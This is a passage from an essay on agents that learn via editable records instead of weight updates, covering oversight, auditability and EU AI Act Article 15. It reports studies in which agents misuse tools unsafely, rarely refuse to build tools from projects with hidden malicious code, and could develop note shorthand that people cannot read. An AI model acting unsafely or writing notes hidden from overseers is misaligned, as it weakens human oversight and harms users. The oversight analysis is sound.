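The tester would then have to repeat the test whenever the record changed in an important way, and each customer's agent would have a different record.

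Checking each new entry by itself isn't enough either. In 25 pairs of tasks, Shao and colleagues had agents make a tool for one task and then gave them a similar task in which security mattered more. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In nearly half of these failures, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent made a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much reusing tools increased unsafe behavior, and an agent that wrote new code for every task might have done just as badly.

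Agents can also take tools from outside sources. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when instructed to assess safety first.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. Whatever the figures are, a safety result for a frozen model applies only to the model with the record it had during the test.

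### Records that people can read and undo

The same study also gives an argument for frozen weights. Deleting the coding agent's strategies should return it to refusing 99.4% of the harmful requests, because its model never changed. Deletion is quick, though the agent loses any useful advice the strategies contained. Shao and colleagues had much less success repairing a small model that had trained itself. Additional safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

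Developers can restore an old copy of a model's weights too, if they kept one. But that removes everything the model has learned since, whereas an editor can remove one bad note from a record and keep the rest. Added weights, as in low-rank adaptation, fall in between, because a developer can detach the whole set but can't easily remove a single lesson.

Lin and colleagues make a similar case with an agent that computes statistics from a company's server logs. When an update renames a field in the logs, the agent starts to fail. Retraining the model to handle the new name would mix a small, local repair into weights that affect everything the model does. Their system instead writes a new function for reading the logs, tests it and adds it to the record. It also tracks where each edit came from so that people can audit and reverse it, and it can send riskier edits to a person for approval.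 Lin and colleagues describe updates to the weights as "opaque and difficult to govern". They are arguing for their own system, but they seem right about this.

They also point out that a record can stay with the customer, so the agent can improve without sending private data to the model's developer. But the developer may then not know what system its model has become part of.

Being able to read a record is less useful when the record is huge. The first Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read it all, but no such program exists to check an agent's notes on how to treat customers.

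Reading a short record doesn't necessarily reveal its effects either. Few people would have seen a safety problem in a workflow that answers three times, or expected trivia about honey in a prompt to ruin a model's mathematics, as it did when GEPA was used to search for harmful prompts. A record may also contain a neural network that the agent trained, and its weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

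Agents might also start writing notes that people can't follow. The reward that *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes for useful notes doesn't depend on whether people can understand them, so training could favour a private shorthand. Developers could counter this by also rewarding notes that a human reader, or a different model, can use correctly.

Deletion also has limits. Lessons written for one model often help another, so they are worth copying, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. When a team of agents shares a record, a bad lesson may already have shaped other entries by the time somebody finds it.

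Even so, people can work on most of these problems with ordinary tools such as version histories, access controls and tests. Developers would lose many of these tools if they put what a system learns on the job into its weights, as Sutton would like. He sees frozen weights as a defect of current systems, but for oversight they are one of the better features.

### "Continue to learn" in the EU AI Act

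The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also has to distinguish systems that learn in use from those that do not. Under its definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same inputs may produce different results.

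A frozen model with a growing record seems to fit this description. The shopping agent that looked for a user's first purchase gave a wrong answer without notes and the right one with them. The notes changed the model's input, but the definition concerns the whole system, and its input was the same user question both times. This question matters little here, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never changes can still be an AI system under the Act.

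Article 15 matters more because it imposes a duty on providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. If these systems "continue to learn" after release, providers must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In a feedback loop, a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. For instance, a recruitment agent might record that most of the people it recommended came from one university, treat this as a sign of quality and recommend even more people from there.

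The duty may not cover such an agent if its weights are frozen. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, favours a narrow reading, under which the duty covers only systems that update their parameters during use. Feedback loops in other systems might still fall under the Act's general requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and robust. The narrow reading matches how engineers often use "learn", and it avoids treating every program with a database as a learner.

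The provision's wording and purpose seem to favour a broader reading. It refers to systems, not models, and the recruitment agent's notes are outputs that become inputs for later decisions. The harm to a rejected applicant is the same whether the bias is in a note or in a model weight. Neither reading is certain to prevail. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

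The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and lists codes for the types of system that an assessment body is qualified to check. One code is for systems that "learn from their environment", but it excludes those covered by another code for emerging technologies, which include "Agentic AI". The exclusion would be unnecessary if no agentic system could also learn from its environment. This is a small clue to what Article 15 means, but it doesn't settle the question, because the codes only sort systems for assessment and don't specify where the learning has to take place.

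The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls this monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to "learn". Monitoring suits a growing record better than a single test before sale does. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could use it to specify when a changed record calls for a new test.

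None of the Article 15 duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of one.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only adds notes, as its provider designed it to, probably hasn't changed its design, though one that rewrites its own code, like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, arguably has. On this reading, a company could start selling a recruitment agent to private employers in November 2027 and let it keep adding notes for years without Article 15 applying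 to it.
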